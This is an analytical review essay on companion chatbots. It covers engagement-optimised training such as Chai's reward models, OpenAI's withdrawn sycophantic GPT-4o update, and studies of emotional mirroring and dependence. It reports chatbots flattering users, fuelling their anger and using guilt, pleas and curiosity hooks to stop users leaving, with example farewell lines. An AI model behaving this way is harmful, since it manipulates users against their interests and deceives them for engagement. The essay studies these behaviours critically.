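Companion services earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that all three benefit from engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. Of the six apps studied, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all but Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium extras. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) quotes a user who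 found that arguing with a chatbot quickly used up the free messages, after which the user had to pay.

An app that shows advertisements can earn more from each extra minute of use, but a subscriber pays the same whether she chats for ten minutes or all night, and every reply costs the company money to generate. A subscription service therefore has more reason to want her to renew next month than to keep her chatting for another hour.

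XiaoIce's makers openly aimed for long conversations. Shum and colleagues proposed judging a social chatbot by its average number of conversation turns per session, where more is better. They expected one turn from a web search, one to three from a personal assistant and at least ten from a social chatbot. XiaoIce averaged 23. Its longest session in China had 7,151 turns and lasted over 29 hours. Shum and colleagues present such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users, but a conversation that long could also signal a problem.

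A chatbot can easily lengthen a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means. Zhou and colleagues point out that this drives people away in the long run, so they averaged XiaoIce's turns per session over one to six months and also counted its active users.

Longer sessions don't always go with more frequent visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined the heaviest users of Zo, Microsoft's American counterpart to XiaoIce. The tenth of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the tenth with the longest sessions had fewer of them. "More use" can therefore mean longer sessions or more frequent ones, and training for one might not achieve the other. This doesn't show that long chats put people off, since someone who has talked all afternoon may have less to say that evening.

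### Training on engagement signals

The clearest published example of training for engagement comes from the companion app Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. They then trained a reward model, a smaller model that scores candidate replies, to predict whether the user would keep chatting, given the conversation so far and the reply.

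For each user message, GPT-J wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest score:

$$r^{*} = \underset{r \in \{r_1, \dots, r_4\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; P(\text{user carries on} \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$

The training labels came from what users did. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, so nobody had to judge whether it was kind, true or sensible.

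The researchers also trained one reward model to predict whether the user would leave a reply alone instead of asking for another version, and another to predict both events. They tested all three models on separate groups of new users over 30 days and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention here is the share of users still using the chatbot on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention |
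| --- | --- | --- |
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

This is strong evidence that at least one companion company trained for engagement and that the training worked. It also shows that lengthening chats is different from improving retention, since the version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. According to the paper's summary, conversations up to 70% longer translate into a retention gain of more than 30%, but no version in the retention test lengthened conversations by more than 23.6%.

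However, Irvine and colleagues didn't measure emotion. The winning replies could have been warmer than the others, but they could also have been more suspenseful, more sexual or just more coherent, which was a considerable advantage in a chatbot of that period. They also found that a one-second delay in replies shortened conversations by 3% and a two-second delay by 6%, so people evidently stop chatting for reasons unrelated to how the chatbot handles their feelings.

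### How rewarding approval can favour validation

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that emotional validation can increase without anyone intending it. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

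Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company said its changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users liked it in A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions.

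This could happen with the man whose friend took his car keys at a party. He is still angry when he tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot could take his side or ask why his friend was worried. He is more likely to click thumbs-up if it takes his side, and he clicks while he is angry, before his friend stops answering his calls.

A reward model trained on many such clicks learns that taking an angry user's side gets approval. It can't easily learn to make an exception for users who are wrong, because they often leave out the facts that would show it, and the click doesn't supply them. Further training then makes such replies more common. When the company compares the new version with the old one, users prefer the new one for the same reason they clicked thumbs-up, so the comparison doesn't reveal the problem.

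A small preference can have a large effect if training repeats it. Suppose 30% of a model's candidate replies to angry users take the user's side, and the app chooses one of four candidates, as Chai's did. If the reward model always prefers a reply that takes the user's side, users will see one whenever at least one of the four does so:

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

Suppose the preference is much weaker, so that each reply that takes the user's side is one and a half times as likely to be chosen as each reply that doesn't. The share of such replies then rises from 30% to only about 37%. But if developers retrain the model on the chosen replies and repeat the procedure, the share reaches about 66% after five rounds. Irvine and colleagues planned a similar loop, in which Chai would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

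The GPT-4o update is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce emotional validation, although the diagnosis is OpenAI's own. It is weaker evidence about engagement, because a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, not that they stayed longer or came back. Chai's tests suggest that high ratings and engagement can diverge. A reward model that predicted top ratings of four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more for conversation length than producing replies that users loved.

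Users also complained about the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI withdrew it. People may therefore like validation in a single reply but tire of it over a week, although those who use a companion chatbot for affection may tolerate it longer than those who want practical help.

### Whether mirrored emotion keeps people using a chatbot

The explanation depends most on its least supported premise, that emotional mirroring increases use. In one relevant test, Microsoft released the component of XiaoIce that detects the user's emotion and specifies the emotion of the reply in July 2018. Zhou and colleagues report that this component did not significantly change the number of turns per session, but that active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million within three months.

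In what the researchers describe as an A/B test on users of the social network Weibo, emotional replies appeared to bring people back without making them stay longer. However, a tenfold rise over three months looks more like growth over time than a difference between two groups, and publicity or easier access could have caused much of it. The new component also did more than match emotions, so even a clean comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of matching.

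*Effects of AI Companions' Sycophancy and Emotional Mimicry on Consumers' Continuance Intention*, published in February 2026, reports an online experiment with 636 people in China. The researchers separately varied how sycophantic a companion's words were and whether its nonverbal expression mimicked the user's emotion. The less sycophantic companions provided better social support, which increased people's intention to keep using them.

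If flattery and agreement kept people using a chatbot, the result should have been the opposite. It also seems to conflict with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated sycophantic replies as better. The difference may be that people judge a reply about a quarrel partly by whether it takes their side, but judge a companion by how much they expect it to help them. Someone told he was right may rate the reply highly and still doubt that the chatbot would help much in a crisis.

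Emotional mimicry had a different effect. When the companion mimicked the user's emotion, sycophancy did less damage to emotional support, although it did as much damage as before to informational support. This might look like evidence that mimicry makes a companion more appealing, but it doesn't have to be. Here are two invented patterns of emotional support on a seven-point scale that would both fit that description:

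| | Less sycophantic companion | More sycophantic companion | Cost of sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mimicry | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Mimicry, pattern A | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Mimicry, pattern B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

In pattern A, mimicry makes a sycophantic companion more supportive. In pattern B, it makes the better companion worse and doesn't help the other. A company would want to add mimicry only in pattern A.

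The experiment has other limits as a test of the premise. Participants reported their intentions, and people often abandon apps they meant to keep using. The mimicry was also nonverbal, whereas the mirroring in the Reddit chats was in the wording. The experiment is still a serious problem for any simple version of the engagement argument, because that argument usually treats mirroring and validation together, and they had different effects in the experiment.

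Some users say that validation keeps them paying. Hiniker and colleagues quote one who complained to ChatGPT that it was seducing them into resubscribing. Their position paper illustrates types of manipulation with examples from three studies, but it doesn't estimate how common such reactions are. Another type is baiting, in which a chatbot starts an argument, for instance by accusing the user of not really loving it, and the user keeps writing to defend herself. If this works, a chatbot can prolong a conversation by upsetting someone who was content.

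### Farewells that prolong a chat without mirroring it

The best experimental evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep people talking concerns the moment when they try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye message and recorded the reply. Two people coded the replies, counting one as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

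| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The paper also calls these "real farewells", though a language model played the user.

The researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, choose a goodbye message from a list and send it. The chatbot gave one of six fixed replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

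| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
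| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

None of these replies mirrors the user, who has only written something like "I'm going to head off now". The most effective one, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," expresses almost no emotion. The plea, which is probably the most emotional of the six, kept people in the conversation for the shortest time of the five manipulative replies.

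In the researchers' analysis, curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people wrote after each of the five manipulative replies. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would still have recorded an increase.

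These results support the general idea that selecting for engagement could make a chatbot manipulative. But they also suggest that such selection might favor suspense instead of mirrored emotion, especially since the hint didn't make people more likely to say they would quit. The effect lasted about a minute and a half, and the participants had only just met the chatbot. It made no difference whether they talked to it for five or 15 minutes beforehand, but neither is much like a year with the same companion, so the experiment can't show whether months of shared joy and sympathy bring people back.

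The audit can't show why the chatbots behave this way either. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some services exploit farewells to keep people engaged, and they cite Flourish as evidence that a different purpose leads to different behaviour. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so a possessive reply could come from a creator's description of a jealous boyfriend. Chai, which had published its method of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of clingy farewells among the five commercial services. We wouldn't expect this if engagement training were the main cause, though Chai's system may have changed between 2023 and the audit.

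### Human dialogue, raters and users' own choices

Chatbots could have learned to match emotions from human dialogue before any company trained them for engagement. XiaoIce's makers also selected for empathy by hand. According to Zhou and colleagues, they collected human conversations from the internet and kept only pairs of messages in which the reply was empathetic and suited XiaoIce's persona. The system later added its own chats to this database, and by 2018, 70% of its replies came from those chats. Its designers did want engagement, but they built in the empathy deliberately rather than having it emerge from training with a reward model that favored longer conversations.

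Chai's use of novels raises a similar possibility. Fictional characters fall in love, despair and beg each other to stay more often than most people do, so a model trained on their dialogue may produce emotional replies even if it was never rewarded for holding users' attention.

The preferences of raters are another possible cause, since paid raters may like warm replies even if they never use the product as a companion. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026), in *INTIMA*, offer some evidence that companion-like behaviour doesn't require a companion product. Their benchmark consists of messages such as one from a user who feels that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. Another language model then labels the replies for eight kinds of behaviour:

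| Companion-reinforcing | Boundary-maintaining |
| --- | --- |
| Agreeing without appropriate nuance | Recommending human support |
| Using human-like expressions | Saying it can't replace a professional |
| Keeping the user engaged longer than they need | Pointing out that it is software |
| Presenting itself as better than people | Refusing a human-like role |

The researchers tested five general-purpose models. Gemma-3 was the most sycophantic and the most inclined to keep users engaged, while Phi-4 ranked lowest on both measures. Gemma-3 was also the most human-like, and Phi-4 was the most likely to direct users to other people. Google and Microsoft publish these two models for anyone to download and earn nothing directly from longer chats with downloaded copies, so direct income from longer chats can't explain the difference.

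Kaffee and colleagues conclude that companion-like behaviour emerges from instruction tuning, when developers train a model to follow requests and give the kind of answer people want. This is plausible, but all five models had already been through that stage, so the results can't separate its effect from that of the human writing they learned from earlier. The labels also need careful interpretation, because a reply that ends by asking whether anything is on the user's mind may count as an attempt to keep them engaged, though a friend might ask the same question out of concern.

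Commercial pressure could still affect chatbots' warmth through raters and users. The researchers found that GPT5-mini kept firmer boundaries than the earlier o4-mini, but that users criticised it as "colder". A company that receives many such complaints has a reason to make its next model warmer, even if it never looks at session length.

Users can also influence replies more directly, by regenerating them. Someone who regenerates every flat answer will end up with an enthusiastic chat log, but regenerating can also remove emotion. One person Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had a companion that kept begging her not to abandon it. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she regenerated the reply, which made her feel guilty.

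At Chai, these choices also became training data. When one user rejected a dull reply, the reward model learned to avoid similar replies to other users. Users' steering and engagement training are therefore not always competing explanations.

### Comparisons that could settle the question

The explanations make different predictions about when mirroring should appear:

| Main cause | When mirroring should increase |
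| --- | --- |
| Human dialogue | Before developers tune the model on anyone's preferences |
| Raters' liking for warmth | After training on paid raters' choices |
| Design for engagement | After training on continued chats or return visits |
| Users' steering | When users can write the persona or regenerate replies |

To test them, researchers could compare the same model before and after engagement training. Using the same persona for both versions and no option to regenerate, they would measure Δ, the extra joy in replies to happy messages compared with neutral ones. The effect of the training on mirroring is then

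$$E = \Delta_{\text{after}} - \Delta_{\text{before}}$$

If the model only became more cheerful with everyone, E would be zero. A clearly positive E would show that engagement training increased the mirroring of joy. Researchers should also train another copy of the original model on paid raters' choices. If its mirroring increased just as much, the increase wouldn't require training on engagement.

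It would be easier to start with Chai's data. Irvine and colleagues published anonymised conversations along with their models and code. Researchers could generate four candidate replies to each message, score how closely each one matches the user's emotion, and check whether the reward model tends to score the closest match highest. This would directly test whether a real engagement signal favours mirroring, though only for a chatbot from 2023.

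Even a positive result would not show that mirroring increases use, since a reward model can be wrong about what users want. To test whether it does, a company would have to randomly assign consenting users to a companion that shares their emotions or one that only acknowledges them, keep the advice the same, and record who returns over several months. Companies already run A/B tests of this kind to choose between models, so the main obstacle is probably that they have little reason to publish the results.

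### Design remedies and the law

Hiniker and colleagues propose that developers should never optimise for engagement or attachment. They would allow a chatbot to encourage attachment only when this serves a specific goal the user has, as it might in therapy. They also want chatbots to guide people back towards human relationships, and they want developers to test for manipulative behaviour with benchmarks based on research into unhealthy relationships. Finally, they suggest having a team of chatbots serve each user, so that the user doesn't become attached to one apparently continuous character.

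A ban on training for engagement would remove one incentive for manipulation, but it might do little about mirroring if models learn it from human dialogue or raters' preferences. The ban would also have to cover the choice of which finished version to release. Otherwise a company could train ten variants without any engagement signal and release the one that brought the most users back.

Developers can also change what they reward. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would adjust the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. Kaffee and colleagues suggest changing the rewards for particular behaviours, because the companion-like traits they measured were largely independent of one another. Developers might therefore be able to reduce a chatbot's attempts to keep users engaged without making it less warm. Farewells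 seem the easiest case, since a chatbot can say a friendly goodbye without trying to prolong the conversation.

Laws on companion chatbots have so far focused on disclosure and crises. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companion services to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar procedure. It also requires services to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The break reminders address long sessions directly, but neither law prohibits training for engagement or regulates how a chatbot responds to a user's joy or anger.

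The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm, including harm that accumulates over time. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is still unlikely to prevent the harm a chatbot can do by reinforcing someone's negative emotions over weeks or years, because each conversation may seem insignificant. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI will protect them, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust. The farewell experiment gives this doubt some support, since 42.8% of the participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply answered it politely, even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

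## Effects on attachment, loneliness and dependence

Chu and colleagues suspect that emotional mirroring can eventually make people dependent on a chatbot. In the driving test example, the user feels understood when the chatbot tells her it is proud of her. Over the following weeks she confides in it more and grows close to it. Later she talks to it when she would once have called her sister, and she is distressed when the service goes down.

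This account adds dependence to the intimacy model. It has several links, and the Reddit chats contain direct evidence for only the first.

| Link | Evidence in the Reddit chats | What researchers would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot mirrors the user's emotion | Both speakers' messages | |
| The user feels understood and cared for | None | The user's own ratings |
| The user confides more and grows closer | More first-person words in emotional messages | Disclosure and closeness over weeks |
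| The user comes to depend on the chatbot | None | Distress at separation, loss of control, effects on daily life |

More frequent use of first-person words is weak evidence of self-disclosure. Chu and colleagues found that users wrote words such as "I" and "my" more often when their emotions spiked, and they infer that users were revealing things about themselves. But people usually need the word "I" to express a feeling, and in role-play it can refer to a fictional character.

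Even if every link is real, the overall effect could be small. Suppose that mirroring, felt responsiveness, closeness and dependence each raise the next by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation of their own. If mirroring has no other route to dependence, its total effect is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

standard deviations, which would be very hard to detect. Dependence may also have causes unrelated to mirroring, such as a chatbot's constant availability. And influence can run the other way, since someone who already depends on a chatbot will probably bring it more emotional messages, which gives it more emotion to mirror.

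### Who posts in companion forums

The same chatbot may affect a contented user and a desperate one quite differently. To learn more about who uses companion chatbots, Chu and colleagues examined which other forums the members of companion forums use. They added 392 forums on subjects such as mental health, addiction and lifestyle, with 9.2 million users in total, and used an algorithm to map all the forums so that those with many members in common were close together.

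To measure a trait, the researchers chose pairs of forums that share a topic but differ in that trait. One pair for coping style was a forum called "crippling alcoholism" and one for Alcoholics Anonymous. The average direction from the first member of each pair to the second gives an axis, and a forum's score is its position along it:

$$\text{score}(c) = v_c \cdot \frac{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)}{\left\lVert \sum_i (b_i - a_i) \right\rVert}$$

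Here v_c is the position of forum c, and a_i and b_i are the positions of the two forums in pair i. Compared with forums about dating, marriage, friendship and family, companion forums skewed younger and more male, and were closer to maladaptive coping and to addiction-related communities.

These scores describe forums and can mislead us about their members. Suppose a companion forum and a marriage forum have 1,000 members each, and that 100 members of the first also post in the "crippling alcoholism" forum, compared with 20 of the second. The companion forum will score closer to the maladaptive end, although 900 of its members never post in the alcoholism forum and some of the 100 who do may be worried relatives. We also don't know whether any of those 100 shared the chats in the corpus, because the scores cover everyone who posted or commented.

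Chu and colleagues write that many of the conversations come from "younger and more vulnerable users". That may be true, but their method can't establish it. Much of the role-play in the corpus draws on games and anime, whose fans are often young and male, so that shared interest could explain part of the user profile even if the users aren't especially vulnerable.

### Surveys and usage records

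In the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that adults who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. The study surveyed people only once and varied nothing about the chatbots, so this is a correlation. Using a chatbot for companionship may make people unhappy, or people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek it. The second explanation is plausible because the most personal disclosures in the donated chats concerned things like bereavement, abuse and suicidal thoughts, which the chatbot presumably didn't cause.

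This study also measures "intensive" use in an unusual way. Only one of the seven questions is about time spent per day. Others ask whether the user is proud of using chatbots, feels out of touch without them, or would be sorry if they disappeared. Answers about behaviour and attitude were so closely correlated (0.88) that the researchers averaged all seven. This is a reasonable way to build a scale, but a user can score as more intensive because she is more attached, even if she spends no more time chatting. We therefore can't tell from the link between intensity and low well-being whether long hours or strong feelings matter more.

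*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined how common emotional use is on a general assistant. The researchers ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million conversations from OpenAI's records, looking for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. They focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

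Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, these signs mostly stayed level or declined over time, and increased for a minority. If mirroring reliably drew people into ever more emotional exchanges, we might have expected the signs to increase. However, people were classed as heavy users because they sent an exceptional number of voice messages on a single day. Many were probably at a peak in their use that day, so some decline was likely anyway.

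One of the classifiers is meant to detect mirroring by ChatGPT, but the study's conclusions concern emotional signs and heavy use in general. Phang and colleagues write that their findings don't clearly connect specific features of the chatbot with the harms that other researchers fear. In their survey of 4,076 users, the minority who considered ChatGPT a friend had more affectionate and support-seeking conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's replies created the friendship.

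### Experiments on warmth and expressiveness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomised trial, described in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

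The two voices come closest to a test of warmth. Instructions made one emotionally responsive and expressive and the other professional and distant. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day on average, to the neutral voice for 5.56 minutes, and to the text version for 4.35 minutes. After four weeks, the voice groups compared with the text group as follows, with time spent held constant:

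| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The more expressive, engaging voice evidently didn't cause a large increase in dependence. But the differences are tiny, and adjusting for time spent makes them hard to interpret. Six minutes a day is typical for users of the engaging voice but more than most text users spend, so comparing people at that level of use means comparing an average voice user with an unusually enthusiastic text user. That alone could make text look worse.

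In one experiment, people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so these results are correlational. The correlations are also modest. The one between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

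In the study by Fang and colleagues, participants who believed that ChatGPT shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it at the end (β = 0.04). Those who believed that it recognised their negative emotions and showed concern socialised slightly more with other people (β = 0.05). These results fit the distinction between joining someone in despair and comforting them. However, the researchers measured both beliefs at the end of the study, and people who have come to depend on a chatbot may be more inclined to believe that it shares their feelings. The researchers treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

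They also suggest that "conversational mirroring" may help explain why text users were more dependent, meaning that the text version disclosed about as much as its users did, while the voice versions disclosed more than their users. This similarity in average self-disclosure doesn't show that ChatGPT matched users' joy or sadness from one message to the next.

The trial provides some evidence that a chatbot's emotion doesn't reliably spread to its user. The engaging voice sounded happier and showed more emotional signs than the neutral one, but its users didn't consistently show more. If this holds for companion chatbots, a cheerful chatbot will often fail to start the feedback loop in which chatbot and user respond to each other with growing excitement. But 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end.

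The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The researchers also took the starting measurement of dependence after the first week, so if people became attached within days, the trial would have missed much of that change.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied relationship-seeking behaviour in finer steps over 20 sessions. The researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they can add or subtract while it writes. A positive multiplier made the model seek a relationship with the user, a negative one made it avoid one, and multipliers further from zero strengthened the effect. Using several multipliers lets researchers test whether a moderately warm chatbot affects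 people differently from an extremely warm one, which comparing two voices can't show. But a model can seek closeness without following the user's feelings, for example by telling a grieving man how much it enjoys his company.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The strongest experimental evidence on relationships is about chatbots that agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans in advance so they couldn't quietly change the analysis to suit the results.

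In the longest study, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three chatbots, or used none of them. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one offered counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style. The conversations were about situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

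| Result over three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |

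The first two effects are small. With d = 0.20, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Effects this small are still worrying if millions of people use such chatbots for years, but three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow, level off or disappear.

Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. They came to feel almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this comparison makes human company less satisfying. In their statistical analysis, it accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction, but they didn't randomise how understood people felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker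 than the evidence for the fall.

In another of the five studies, after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that it would take slightly more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The man whose friend took his car keys might therefore skip the conversation he most needs to have with her.

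These studies varied sycophancy, so they can't show what emotional mirroring does. They may not completely isolate agreement either. A second model removed validating or affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. If it sometimes deleted sentences such as "that must have been hard", the neutral chatbot became less empathetic as well as less sycophantic, and some of the effect could come from the difference in empathy.

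People also want to return to chatbots that agree with them. When Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about half a point more likely to use it again. In the last of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, most often saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The experiment with 636 people in China found the opposite for sycophantic companions, so this preference may depend on what people want from the chatbot. Wanting to continue a pleasant conversation does not in itself indicate dependence.

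### A robot that matches emotions

Few experiments have varied emotional matching itself. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) did so with NAO, a small humanoid robot that interviewed 42 university students about studying, sleep and coffee. In the neutral condition, the robot followed a fixed script. In the other condition, software identified the main emotion in the student's last answer, and the robot chose from eight emotional versions of its next line. Its eyes changed colour to match, such as blue for sadness.

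Students rated the matching robot as much more emotionally responsive (29.1 compared with 22.3), and also rated it higher for understanding and trust. This supports the link from mirroring to felt responsiveness, at least in a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes. There was less support for the next link, because students who talked to the matching robot didn't express more emotion or disclose more about themselves overall. The experiment didn't measure attachment, loneliness or dependence.

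Even the positive result may have a cause other than matching. The matching robot expressed emotions and had coloured eyes, while the neutral one expressed none and had its eye lights off. Any emotional robot might have seemed more responsive, including one that was sad when the student was happy. A third group whose robot expressed randomly chosen emotions would have shown whether matching made the difference.

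The analysis also leaves out eight students from the matching group, five because of technical faults and three because the robot had misread their emotions too often. The students whose emotions it read well may have been more expressive or more willing to engage, so the two groups, now 34 students in total, are no longer properly randomised.

Some of the statistics are wrong too. Buracchio and colleagues report that students attributed significantly more desires and intentions to the matching robot (p = 0.048), but the t-value they give, 1.16 with 32 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. The average scores on that questionnaire also exceed 10, which the paper gives as the maximum for each part. The result for emotional responsiveness is better supported, since its t-value of 3.43 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002.

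### Comfort and support

A chatbot's emotional replies can also help people. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one user described Character.AI as an outlet where they could chat without anxiety or fear of judgement. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which even brief chatbot use reduced loneliness, and Chu and colleagues mention users who believe that a companion eased their distress or kept them from suicide. Users' accounts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but that isn't a reason to dismiss them. An hour of relief is valuable to someone who is panicking at three in the morning, even if their loneliness score is the same a month later.

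Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed some of the immediate benefits experimentally. In a study of 391 people, those who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot rated its emotional support (d = 0.54) and its support for their self-esteem (d = 0.73) higher than those who talked to the neutral one did. They didn't find its information more useful. In the three-week study, people also felt better after each conversation with the sycophantic chatbot.

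Despite these good feelings, the sycophantic chatbot had no different effect on participants' emotional well-being over the three weeks than the other two did. Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar results from other studies of about the same length, including the one with steering vectors. These results count against both the most optimistic claims for emotional chatbots and the idea that a few weeks of validation make most people miserable.

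A service could try to keep comforting users but stop flattering them, since a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing what the user does. The results for the neutral chatbot are somewhat encouraging, because its users also felt a little more understood as the weeks passed.

### Reactions to updates, and what counts as attachment

When a company changes a chatbot, some users react as though they had lost someone. An analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts found that negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% around an update to Replika and from 20% to 33% around an update to ChatGPT.

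But the figures can't show why users cared. A user may miss the way her companion seemed to share her feelings, or she may miss its jokes, its memory of her life, or the erotic role-play she was paying for. Some of the anger is probably ordinary annoyance at a product that got worse. The mix of users who post also changes after an update, since satisfied users have little reason to write about it. The share of negative posts can therefore rise even if most users don't mind the update.

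OpenAI's survey suggests milder reactions among ordinary ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues found that heavy users were only slightly more distressed than others by changes to the chatbot's voice or personality. The November 2024 survey asked about such changes in general, whereas the Reddit users were responding to real ones.

Researchers also use "attachment" and "addiction" loosely. A critical review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026 concludes that existing studies have not shown either true attachment or addiction. In psychology, attachment usually means that a person seeks someone out when frightened or hurt, draws security from them and suffers when they are apart. Addiction involves losing control over a habit and continuing despite serious harm.

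Most of these studies use less demanding measures. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants whether they would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available, the average answer was 5.01 out of 7, but people would also be sorry if their favourite café closed. Fang and colleagues used a more demanding scale, which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and their participants averaged only 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. This low average is reassuring about typical users of an assistant, but it could hide a few people with serious problems, and regular users of companion chatbots might score higher.

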